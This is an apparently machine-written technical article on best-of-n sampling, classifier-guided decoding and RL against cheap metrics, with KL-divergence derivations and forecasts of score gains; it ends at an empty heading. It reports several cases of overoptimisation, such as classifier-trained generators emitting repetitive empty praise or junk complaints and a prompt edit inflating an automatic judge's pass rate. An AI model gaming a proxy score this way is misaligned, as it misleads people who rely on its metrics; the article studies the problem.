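# Best-of-n sampling and classifier-guided decoding against cheap metrics

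## Background: three ways to push text toward a computed score

Best-of-n sampling and classifier-guided decoding both steer a language model toward text that scores well on an automatic metric, such as a sentiment classifier's estimate that a review is positive. Best-of-n sampling generates several complete texts and keeps the one with the highest score. Guided decoding changes the probability of each next word as the model writes. Unlike these two methods, the main alternative, reinforcement learning (RL), retrains the model. It adjusts the weights, the internal numbers that determine the model's output, until the model produces high-scoring text by default. All three methods optimize a score that a computer can calculate quickly, and all three can raise that score while making the text worse.

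### Texts as probabilities, metrics as functions

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, given the tokens so far, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of those steps, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write as

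$$\rho(x_0 \cdots x_{n-1}) = \prod_{0 \le k < n} \rho(x_k \mid x_0 \cdots x_{k-1})$$

where ρ is the model and each x is a token. To generate text, a program draws a token from the distribution, appends it, and repeats. Two draws from the same prompt usually differ, and every method below depends on that spread: among the many ways a model might continue a film review, some are already glowing. The model as it stands before anyone selects, steers or retrains is the base model (RL papers often call it the reference policy).

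A cheap metric is a function that takes a text and returns a number using little computation. The standard example is a sentiment classifier. Ziegler and colleagues trained a small network to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and used the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as the score, where p is the network's probability of "positive". The score is 0 when p is 50% and about 8 when p is 99.97%.

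Toxicity scorers do the same job for rude or hateful text. The best known is Perspective API, which *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to rerun experiments that used it with the same scorer.

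Word-overlap scores compare a text with a written reference. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of the text's one- to four-word sequences also occur in the reference, and multiplies the result by a penalty if the text is shorter than the reference. (An eight-word translation with a ten-word reference loses about a fifth of its score, since the penalty is exp(1 − 10/8) ≈ 0.78.) BLEU is crude, but *BLEUBERI* (2025) found that it agrees with human preferences about chatbot answers nearly as well as leading reward models (networks trained to predict human ratings), and reports that it also works as a training reward.

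*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) reported an earlier, less favourable result. A model trained by RL on ROUGE, a similar overlap score for summaries, got the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores in the comparison, but human raters found its summaries the least readable. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and references differ. But a metric that agrees with people on ordinary text may not agree with them on text optimised against that metric.

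Two further metrics need no learned component. One is length, and the other is the share of required items that a text completes, such as the fraction of a test suite that a program passes. Both leave out most of what matters. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a test suite covers only some of what a program should do. If a score goes up with length and ignores correctness, every method can raise it without making the text more correct, since training can make a model wordier and selection can keep the wordiest candidates.

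Checklists can also be too strict. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) wrote a rule-based checker that tested whether the second line of a couplet was in iambic pentameter, rhymed with the first line, and ended a sentence. Shakespeare's lines passed 45% of the time, and those from Yang and Klein's steered model passed 44%. They ask readers not to take this near-tie seriously and blame it on the narrowness of the checker.

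### The proxy score and the target

The number that a method actually maximises is the proxy score. The thing people want that number to stand for is the target.

Suppose a shop wants sample reviews that sound like a satisfied customer and tell the reader something about a coat. It generates reviews and scores them with a sentiment classifier. "The zip has survived two winters, though the sleeves run short" meets both aims. "Amazing!! Love it, love it, best ever!!" contains no useful information about the coat, but it will probably score higher because it has no complaints and every word raises the "positive" score. The classifier doesn't measure whether a review is informative, so optimizing hard enough for its score produces empty praise.

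Gromadskii, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDRF*, ran the reverse experiment, with complaints in place of praise. Their generator, trained on Amazon fashion reviews, was a masked diffusion model, which fills in blanked-out tokens over several passes instead of working from left to right. The proxy score was the log probability a fixed classifier gave to "one star". After RL on that score alone, the generator's reviews averaged −0.008, corresponding to a probability of about 99%, while genuine one-star reviews averaged −0.950, or about 39%.

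Many real one-star reviews could pass for two-star ones, so that gap isn't a defect in itself. The problem is that the samples scoring above the real reviews were repetitive strings about junk, garbage and zero stars, and 906 out of 1,000 hit the 127-token limit without ending. Perplexity, a second metric that measures how improbable a text is under another language model, didn't reveal the problem either. It was better for the repetitive samples than for the generator's output before RL (76.9 against 91.7, where lower is better), presumably because repetition is easy to predict.

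Researchers usually don't optimise the target directly, mostly because measuring it takes people, who are slow and don't always agree. Ziegler and colleagues asked human labelers to pick the most "positive and happy" of four continuations of a passage of fiction. Two labelers chose the same one 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Even the researchers agreed with one another only about 62% of the time. Experiments therefore tend to use a stand-in for the target, either a panel of human judges or a stronger "gold" scorer that the optimisation doesn't use.

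The stand-in is noisy, but it can still reveal a bad proxy. Ziegler and colleagues compared a model trained on the Amazon classifier with one trained on 5,000 human choices, and the labelers preferred the second in 77% of contexts. A penalty kept both models close to ordinary prose, so gibberish doesn't explain the result. A classifier fitted to product reviews isn't a very good measure of how happy a scene in a novel is.

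### Select, steer or retrain

Best-of-n sampling needs only samples and a scorer for finished texts, so it works even on a model that one can only query from outside. Only the ranking matters. As *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) notes, any rescaling of the score that preserves the order of the texts leaves the winner unchanged. Every answer takes n generations and n scorings, but the extra computation can be worthwhile. OpenAI reports that picking the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, its web-browsing question-answerer, beat the version it had trained with RL, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

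Guided decoding needs more access to the base model, because the program has to read and change its next-token probabilities. It also needs a classifier that can judge unfinished text. A classifier built for whole reviews has little information to use after "The film was". Yang and Klein therefore trained theirs on every opening fragment of each example, using the label of the completed text, so that it estimates which label the finished text will have. Some of the computation happens before decoding (for the couplets, they sampled 10 million texts from the base model as training data). The rest happens at every token, when the classifier scores the 200 most likely continuations, so Yang and Klein kept it small relative to the language model.

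RL fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights and a training run. The model generates texts, the metric scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. Training accounts for nearly all of the added compute. Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled continuations per run, after which generating a new text took no more compute than before.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that if only the average score counts, the optimal model emits the single highest-scoring text every time. Ziegler and colleagues came close to this when they trained a model without a penalty for diverging from the base model. It responded to quite different passages of fiction with nearly the same string of exclamation marks and stray adverbs, and its outputs scored 99.97% positive on average.

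### How far the output has moved

That penalty requires a way of measuring how far a new distribution has moved from the base model's. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution P and a base distribution Q,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible texts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

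Suppose the base model writes a positive review half the time and a negative one half the time, and some method shifts this to 90% and 10%. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. It would be ln 2, about 0.69 nats, if every review became positive, and zero if nothing changed. Swapping the two distributions in the first calculation gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37. This is one reason Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cautions that the common phrase "KL distance" is imprecise, because a true distance would be the same in both directions.

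Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so in practice one estimates the divergence by sampling from the new distribution and averaging the difference between the two log probabilities. OpenAI gives a rule that makes larger values easier to picture. If a method keeps only the base-model samples that fall in some set, the divergence is minus the log of the probability that a sample falls in that set. By this rule, ten nats, the level Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their human-judged sentiment runs, corresponds to restricting the model to something it produces about once in 22,000 tries.

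Selection pressure is how hard a method pushes on the score. It depends on n in best-of-n, on the classifier's weight in guided decoding, and on the length of training and the size of the penalty in RL. These settings can't be compared directly, so researchers plot average score against KL divergence instead. The reward-KL frontier is the highest average score attainable at each divergence.

A method can get a perfect average score and still fall short of the frontier. Suppose the base model writes negative reviews half the time, specific praise a quarter of the time and empty praise a quarter of the time, and the score is 1 for either kind of praise and 0 otherwise. A method that drops the negative reviews and leaves the rest in proportion gets a perfect average at a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the base model. A method that writes only empty praise gets the same average at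 ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The second method is off the frontier because it moves twice as far from the base model without scoring higher.

If the scores change slightly, to 0.99 for empty praise and 0.90 for specific praise, the far end of the frontier becomes pure empty praise, because no other distribution averages 0.99. A method can therefore be perfectly efficient at raising the proxy score and still produce text that nobody wanted.

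Ziegler and colleagues drew an early version of this plot for their Amazon classifier. Because the score was a known function, they could estimate the frontier by reweighting many base-model samples. Their RL runs fell well short of it after two million continuations, but longer training closed most of the gap. Later papers often use the same plot for positive continuations of IMDB film reviews. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) does so by varying the strength of the penalty, and describes the ideal as the top left corner, with full reward and minimal divergence.

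KL divergence from the base model is a poor guide to harm, though it is a convenient axis. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that RL moves further in KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, and concluded that KL is inadequate for comparing the two. Wahi argues more generally that a small move from the base model can reach a nearby flaw in the score, and that the score can remain accurate even after a large move.

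Goodhart's law summarizes what goes wrong: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here "target" means the proxy score being pursued, not the real aim. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in an open-science glossary, traces that wording to Strathern in 1997. The economist Charles Goodhart's own version was about statistical regularities that collapse once someone uses them for control.

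Optimising for a proxy score can fail to different degrees. Wahi describes a production system in which an edited prompt raised an automatic judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge scored highly, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Overoptimisation is the worse case, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the target falls.

It is still unclear whether selecting, steering and retraining exploit the same flaws when given the same flawed score, and how much optimization each needs before it does. It is also unclear how much of the result, from the gain in score to the point where the target starts to get worse, we can predict from the base model's own samples.

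## How best-of-n changes what the model outputs

Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n independent samples, picking at random if several share the top score. Over many runs on the same prompt, its outputs follow a new distribution, in which high-scoring texts are more common than in the base model's. This distribution has a short formula, which can be used to calculate how often the winner beats an ordinary sample and how far the distribution is from the base model's, without running best-of-n.

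### The winner's distribution

Best-of-n is easier to analyze if we replace each text's score with its rank u, the share of the base model's output for the same prompt that scores no higher. A review with u = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of what the base model would write. If no two texts tie, the rank of a fresh sample from the base model is uniform between 0 and 1 for any metric, because 30% of samples land in the bottom 30%, and so on for every other share.

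The winner ranks below u only if all n samples do. Each sample does so with probability u, so the probability for all of them is uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank:

$$f_n(u) = n\,u^{n-1}$$

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, write best-of-n as a reweighting of the base model. A text's probability under best-of-n is its base probability times n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the text's rank among the base model's outputs, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). For n = 16, the multiplier is 16 for the best text and 1/2,048 for a text of median rank. It exceeds 1 only above a rank of about 0.83, so best-of-16 makes the top 17% of the base model's output more likely and the rest less likely.

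The winner's average rank is the integral of u·n·uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1). This is also its win rate against one fresh sample from the base model, since a text of rank u outscores a fresh sample with probability u. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive the win rate without calculus in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The fresh sample and the other n are all equally likely to be the highest, so the fresh one beats the winner with probability 1/(n + 1).

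Best-of-4 therefore wins 80% of the time and best-of-16 about 94%. A win here means a higher proxy score, and a person comparing the same two texts might well disagree. The win rate flattens quickly, though the average score can keep rising long after that.

### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

The KL divergence is the log of the multiplier, averaged over winners:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln u \; du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

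The last step follows because the remaining integral equals −1/n. The divergence therefore depends only on n, not on the model, the prompt or the metric.

| n | Win rate against one fresh sample | KL divergence by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 99.998% | 10.0 |

When n is large, the KL divergence between best-of-n's output and the original model's is almost one nat below ln n. OpenAI points out that ln n is a natural first guess, because best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution. The true figure is lower because the winner often comes from further down. With n = 16, about 36% of winners fall outside the top sixteenth.

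Each doubling of n adds roughly 0.69 nats of KL divergence from the base model and doubles the compute. Best-of-n can make any single text at most n times as likely as it is under the base model. A text that the base model writes once in a million tries can therefore turn up at most 64 times in a million under best-of-64, however high its score.

RL has no such limit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes best-of-n as searching "very locally around the initial policy", whereas each RL step starts from wherever the previous step ended. Without a penalty, the KL divergence in its RL runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The gap can be very large in practice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the most heavily selected best-of-n policy used n = 512 and sat at 5.2 nats, while the two final RL policies sat at 14 and 18. Reaching 18 nats by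 selection would take about 180 million samples per summary. (The comparison is slightly loose. The best-of-n samples came from the supervised model at temperature 0.7, a setting that favours likely tokens, and the formula gives the divergence from that sharpened distribution.)

Still, a couple of nats can be a visible change. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives corresponding formulas for other measures, including total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. At n = 16, without ties, total variation is 0.78 out of a maximum of 1. The highest-ranked 17% of base-model output makes up 95% of what best-of-16 returns. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence gives n − 1 − ln n, or 12.2 nats instead of 1.84, because best-of-16 almost never returns the low-ranked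 texts that the base model often writes.

### When texts tie or repeat

Beirami and colleagues proved that ln n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers have treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scoring 1 and the other 0. Best-of-n can at most return the higher-scoring output every time, so the divergence never exceeds about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

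In Mroueh's proof, every sample has a continuous rank, and the formula is exact for those ranks. Real scores and texts are coarser, so several ranks can merge into one outcome. Merging can't make the winner easier to tell apart from an ordinary sample, so it can't increase the divergence and may reduce it.

Suppose that a metric records only whether a program passes its tests, and that 20% of the base model's programs pass. Best-of-16 returns a failing program only if all sixteen fail, which has probability 0.8¹⁶ = 0.028, so its pass rate is 0.972. With random tie-breaking, a passing winner is just an ordinary passing sample. The proportions among passing programs stay as they were, and so do those among failing programs, which leaves the pass rate as the only thing that has changed:

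$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.972 \ln\frac{0.972}{0.2} + 0.028 \ln\frac{0.028}{0.8} \approx 1.44$$

The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16. At n = 64 it gives 3.17 nats, but practically every returned program passes and the true divergence is 1.61. The divergence can't exceed −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats, its value at a pass rate of 100%. Ties also lower the win rate. If a tie counts as half a win, best-of-16 has a win rate of 88.6% here instead of 94.1%, and no n can raise it above 90%. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) gives the general rule that ties can only lower the winner's expected rank.

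Metrics can be coarse in less obvious ways. A suite of five tests has only six possible results. A sentiment probability rounded to two decimals gives the same score to every text above 0.995, the range where best-of-n selects when n is large. If a program breaks ties by choosing the shorter text, length becomes a second metric, and the divergence rises back toward the value given by the formula.

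Even with a finely graded metric, the formula overshoots if the base model is likely to write the same text twice. Beirami and colleagues show that this error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely text. If no long review has a probability above one in a trillion, the error at n = 1,000 is under 0.000002 nats, which is negligible. But when Google's Gemma 9B chat model was given prompts with short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20.

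They propose a better estimate, computed from the winning text's probability under the base model. It handles repeated texts, but their analysis assumes that no two different texts have the same score. On a pass/fail metric, all passing programs share a score while each has a tiny probability, so the estimate would be close to the old formula's value even though the true divergence is much lower. Calculating the divergence from the pass rate, as above, is safer for such a metric.

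*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is one of many papers that use the formula for the horizontal axis of their best-of-n plots. Beirami and colleagues note that the true points can only lie at or to the left of the published ones, so best-of-n does at least as well for its divergence as those plots suggest. The shift is probably negligible for long answers and a finely graded reward model, but with a coarse metric it can change the comparison. In the pass/fail example, going from n = 16 to n = 64 raises the pass rate by less than three points and appears to add 1.34 nats of divergence, but actually adds 0.17. RL's divergence is computed from sampled log probabilities and isn't inflated in this way, so a plot with both methods on one axis would make RL look better than it should relative to best-of-n. Newer theory accounts for this. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment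 with Memory* (2026), for example, uses the formula only as a bound.

### Only the ranking matters

Applying a strictly increasing function to the score does not change what best-of-n outputs, because every text keeps its rank u. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model to imitate best-of-n, using a training objective that also depends only on how texts rank.

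Suppose a sentiment classifier gives two glowing reviews probabilities of 0.98 and 0.999. The gap between them is 0.019 in probability and about 3.0 in log odds. Best-of-n picks the same review on either scale, but RL on the average score depends on the size of the gap, so the choice of scale affects its result. For best-of-n, the scale can even differ from prompt to prompt, because it compares only texts written for the same prompt. If a classifier rates every text half a point too high when the prompt is about a comedy, best-of-n still picks the same text.

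The transformation must be strictly increasing, because capping or rounding a score creates ties and changes the outcome. The invariance also applies only to the final score, not to its components. Suppose the score is sentiment plus a fluency rating, and the 0.98 review is more fluent by one point. It wins if sentiment is entered as a probability and loses if sentiment is entered as log odds. The winner's reported average also depends on the scale, even though the choice of winner doesn't, so a claim that best-of-n "doubled the score" is informative only if the scale is meaningful. Win rates avoid this problem because they depend only on which output scores higher.

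### One pool of samples for every n

Formulas give the win rate and the divergence, but we have to measure how the average score, and especially the average target, changes with n. The obvious way is to run best-of-n many times and average the results, but this takes n samples per measurement and new samples for each n.

*WebGPT* (2021) describes a cheaper estimator. Draw one pool of N samples and sort it by proxy score, from S₁ (lowest) to S_N (highest). Any n samples from the pool are as good as n fresh ones, so one can average the winner's result over every possible subset of size n. There is no need to list the subsets. The sample Sᵢ wins exactly when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 samples below it, so the average is

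$$\hat{R}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, R(S_i)$$

where R can be the proxy score, a held-out scorer or a human rating. The estimate is unbiased for every n up to N.

Say a pool holds five reviews with classifier scores of 0.10, 0.40, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.99, and a human reader rates them 3, 4, 6, 7 and 5 for usefulness, in that order. For n = 2 there are ten pairs. The second-lowest review wins one of them, the third wins two, the fourth three and the top one four. The estimated rating is (1×4 + 2×6 + 3×7 + 4×5)/10 = 5.7. The same five reviews give every other row:

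| n | Average classifier score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 5.0 |

Five reviews are far too few to trust, but in the table the proxy score rises throughout while the rating eventually falls, which is the pattern people use this estimator to look for.

*WebGPT* used the method with a second reward model, trained on separate data, as the held-out scorer. The resulting forecasts matched human preferences well up to n = 64. According to the paper, they will probably become too optimistic at some larger n, when selection starts to exploit errors that the two reward models share. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used the same estimator for its curves of proxy and gold scores.

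The pool should be much larger than the largest n being estimated. The top sample's weight is n/N, so it determines half of the estimate at n = N/2 and all of it at n = N. For pass/fail scores, the sum reduces to the chance that a random subset of the pool contains at least one pass. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this with pass@k, the usual measure for code generation. The binomial coefficients overflow standard floating-point numbers once the pool reaches a few thousand samples. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) avoids this by cancelling factors first, which makes each weight a product of modest fractions.

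### Win rate for a given divergence

Gui and colleagues found the distribution with the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence from the base model. Because the win rate is the average of the rank u, this optimal distribution is the base distribution multiplied by exp(c·u) and rescaled to sum to 1, where c sets the strength. This is an exponential tilt that uses the rank instead of the score.

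Best-of-n instead multiplies by n·uⁿ⁻¹, a different curve, but the results are almost the same. The largest gap is at n = 2, where both distributions are 0.19 nats from the base model. The formulas give a win rate of 66.7% for best-of-2 and about 67.6% for the optimum. At n = 16, the win rates are 94.12% and 94.13%.

The proof assumes that scores are continuous and that no two texts share a score. Gui and colleagues also treat the more realistic case of finitely many texts, and find that the difference vanishes as the probability of each text becomes small. They still assume distinct scores, so the result doesn't cover pass/fail metrics. With a pass/fail metric, however, best-of-n with random tie-breaking is exactly optimal. The win rate depends only on the pass rate, and the way to reach a given pass rate with the least change to the model's distribution is to keep the proportions among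 passing texts and among failing texts the same, as random tie-breaking does.

A small change to the procedure is enough to lose this efficiency. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a method that keeps sampling until a text reaches a fixed score. At the same divergence of 1.84 nats, this threshold method wins 92.0% of the time and best-of-16 wins 94.1%. If the threshold is set so that the method also needs sixteen samples on average, it wins 96.9% of the time, but its divergence rises to 2.77 nats. Best-of-n therefore wins more often at a given divergence, though less often for the same average number of samples.

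In Gui and colleagues' own experiment, which used prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, efficiency in nats did seem to mean fewer side effects. Best-of-8 reached a high win rate with little change in response length, while models trained by other methods had to change length more to win as often. Gui and colleagues also found large differences in length that the estimated KL divergence did not reflect.

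All of these win rates apply only when the score used for selection also decides the winner. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, allow the selection score to be a proxy for the true reward. They measure the proxy's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about which of two base-model samples is better. If that error is small, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves an optimal win rate on the true reward. Earlier theory found best-of-n suboptimal, but it measured success by the average true reward and the proxy's error by squared differences. Rescaling the score changes those differences without changing which sample best-of-n selects. The guarantee depends on choosing n well, because a proxy with a low error rate on typical pairs can still make large errors on rare texts that are likely to be sampled only when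 n is large.

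## Why the score gain from best-of-n can be forecast

The average proxy score of best-of-n is the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from the base model's score distribution. Anyone who knows that distribution well enough can calculate the average for any n, whether 4 or 4,000. Best-of-n involves no learning, so its score doesn't depend on the optimizer, the learning rate or the length of training, as an RL run's score does.

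Write q(u) for the score at rank u, so that q(0.9) is the score that 90% of the base model's texts do not exceed. The winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the average winning score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The model, the prompt and the metric affect only q, and n affects only the weight. Other ways of selecting by rank change only the weight. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the weight (μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)) for Best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of samples, with the average set by μ.

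Going from n samples to n + 1 raises the average best score by ∫F(s)ⁿ(1 − F(s)) ds, where F(s) is the share of texts scoring at most s. Since F(s)ⁿ shrinks as n grows, each extra sample adds less than the one before, whatever the metric. With normally distributed scores, the second sample adds 0.56 standard deviations and the thousandth adds about 0.0003. Since each extra sample takes as much compute as the first, *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* treats these shrinking gains as the method's basic tradeoff.

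### The shape of the scores sets the curve

How quickly the gains shrink depends on the upper tail of the score distribution. The table gives the average gain over one ordinary sample for four distribution shapes, in standard deviations of the base model's scores.

| n | Normal score | Classifier probability, evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Same classifier in log odds | Heavy-tailed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
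| 4 | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.53 | 1.83 | 2.24 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.68 | 2.61 | 4.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.73 | 4.13 | 13.9 |

At n = 4, the shape of the distribution hardly matters for the first three columns, so a forecast based on the standard deviation alone would be close. At n = 1,000, that forecast could be off several-fold.

For a normal score, the gain grows like √(2 ln n) standard deviations. This is only the leading term and approximates the exact value poorly, giving 1.67 at n = 4 and 3.72 at n = 1,000. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that with normal tails, raising the top score a by one unit means multiplying n by roughly exp(a/σ²), a factor that grows with the score. Getting one more standard deviation than best-of-1,000 takes more than 50,000 samples.

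A classifier probability can't exceed 1. If the base model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each text's score equals the fraction of base texts that score lower, so the winner's average score equals its win rate, n/(n + 1). At n = 16 this is already 0.94, leaving little room for further gain.

On the log-odds scale, the same classifier's curve never levels off. The average winner's log odds are 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), which is 3.3 at n = 16 and 7.5 at n = 1,000. Best-of-n picks the same texts on both scales, so whether the method seems to have stopped improving depends partly on the scale used to report the score.

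A pass/fail score is simpler still. If a share p of the base model's outputs pass, then at least one of n passes with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each sample independently has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n samples succeeds is 4% at n = 4, 15% at n = 16, 47% at n = 64 and almost 100% at n = 1,000. Most of the rise happens around n = 1/p, so an accurate forecast depends almost entirely on an accurate estimate of p.

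The last column of the table uses a Pareto distribution in which the share of texts scoring above s is 1/s³, for s ≥ 1. The average winner's score then grows roughly with the cube root of n, and a few rare samples account for most of it. *Extreme bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2014), a paper about deciding where to sample to find a single very large value, proves that an approximately Pareto tail gives the same expected maximum up to a negligible term. The exponent, here 3, must exceed 1, or the average is infinite. An uncapped length metric might behave like this if the base model sometimes gets stuck in a loop.

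When scores have heavy tails, the gain from best-of-n can be calculated if the distribution is known, but it is hard to forecast from samples. One way to estimate the average best-of-1,000 score is to draw a single pool of 1,000 samples and take the top score. With normal scores, 90% of such estimates fall between 2.7 and 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the true average is 3.24. With the Pareto scores, 90% fall between 6.9 and 26.9 on the raw scale, and the true average is 13.5.

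*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses a classical theorem about the maximum of many draws. If the distribution of that maximum settles into a stable shape after rescaling, the shape is one of three: Gumbel for light tails such as the normal's, Fréchet for heavy tails, and Weibull for many bounded scores. The theorem describes large n, and the normal distribution approaches its limit slowly. At n = 32 the approximation was still off by about 3–4% on average.

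### A ceiling on the gain at each KL divergence

It's possible to bound the gain without knowing the exact shape of the scores, provided the tail isn't too heavy. Let s be the score, μ its average under the base distribution Q, and suppose that for every t > 0

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{t(s-\mu)}\right] \le e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

Scores that meet this condition are usually called sub-Gaussian, meaning that their upper tail is no heavier than a normal distribution's. For a normally distributed score, σ is the standard deviation. For a score confined to an interval, σ can always be set to half the interval's width.

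The proof needs one inequality. For any distribution P and any function f for which the expectations are finite,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) + \ln \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[e^{f}\right]$$

Reweighting Q by exp(f) and rescaling it to sum to 1 gives a new distribution. The KL divergence of P from this distribution equals the right-hand side minus the left. A KL divergence is never negative, so the inequality holds.

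Now set f = t(s − μ). Dividing by t and applying the condition on the tail gives

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}_P[s] - \mu \;\le\; \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2·D_KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2·D_KL). So the gain is at most σ√(2·KL).

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives this argument for the true reward in a model where rewards are normally distributed. The argument doesn't depend on what the score measures or how P was produced, so it covers guided decoding and RL as well as best-of-n. Aouad and colleagues compare reward optimization to picking from a series of independent normal draws using noisy preference judgements. Best-of-n on a normal proxy score is the same process without the noise.

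| n | Ceiling √(2·KL) | Exact gain for a normal score | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 91% |
| 16 | 1.92 | 1.77 | 92% |
| 64 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 94% |
| 60,000 | 4.47 | 4.27 | 95% |

When scores are normally distributed, the exponential tilt reaches the ceiling exactly. It shifts the distribution upward without changing its width, and a shift of δ standard deviations produces a divergence of δ²/2 nats. At these divergences, best-of-n therefore falls 5% to 9% short of the attainable average score, but its win rate is nearly optimal.

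The log odds in the earlier table don't meet the tail condition for any value of σ, because their tails are exponential, which is heavier than normal. Best-of-64 gains 2.61 standard deviations on them and best-of-1,000 gains 4.13, both more than σ√(2·KL) gives when σ is the standard deviation. Using a sample standard deviation in that formula gives a rough guide for scores that look normal, but it can be badly wrong for other scores.

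The bound can also be too loose to be useful. When the score is a probability, σ = 1/2 is always valid and gives an upper bound of 0.96 on the gain at n = 16, but the classifier with evenly spread scores gains only 0.44.

### Averaging over prompts

Best-of-n chooses among texts for the same prompt, so forecasting the score gain requires calculating the expected maximum for each prompt and then averaging across prompts. Pooling the scores from all prompts first gives the wrong answer, often by a lot.

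Suppose the base model passes 50% of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest. Best-of-16 then passes almost 100% of the time on the easy half and 15% on the hard half, or 57% overall. Applying the base model's average pass rate of 25.5% to every prompt would wrongly predict 99%.

| n | Forecast from the overall pass rate | True average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 4 | 69% | 49% |
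| 16 | 99% | 57% |
| 64 | 100% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The true curve climbs quickly, slows at around 50%, and then climbs again as the hard prompts start to produce passing samples. No single value of p produces this shape. A sentiment classifier should give a similar curve when some prompts open with praise and others with a complaint.

A wider spread of difficulty across prompts can change the shape of the curve. On any one prompt, the chance that all n samples fail shrinks exponentially with n. But if pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, the average chance that all n fail is 1/(n + 1). This shrinks much more slowly because, at large n, nearly all the remaining failures come from the hardest prompts.

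If every prompt has normal scores, however, the curve keeps its shape even when the prompts differ in average and spread. The average gain is then the average of the prompts' standard deviations times the gain for a standard normal (1.77 at n = 16, for example). The forecast should use the standard deviation within each prompt. The standard deviation of the pooled scores also includes differences between prompts, which best-of-n can't exploit, so using it makes the forecast too high.

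### Forecasting from a pool of samples

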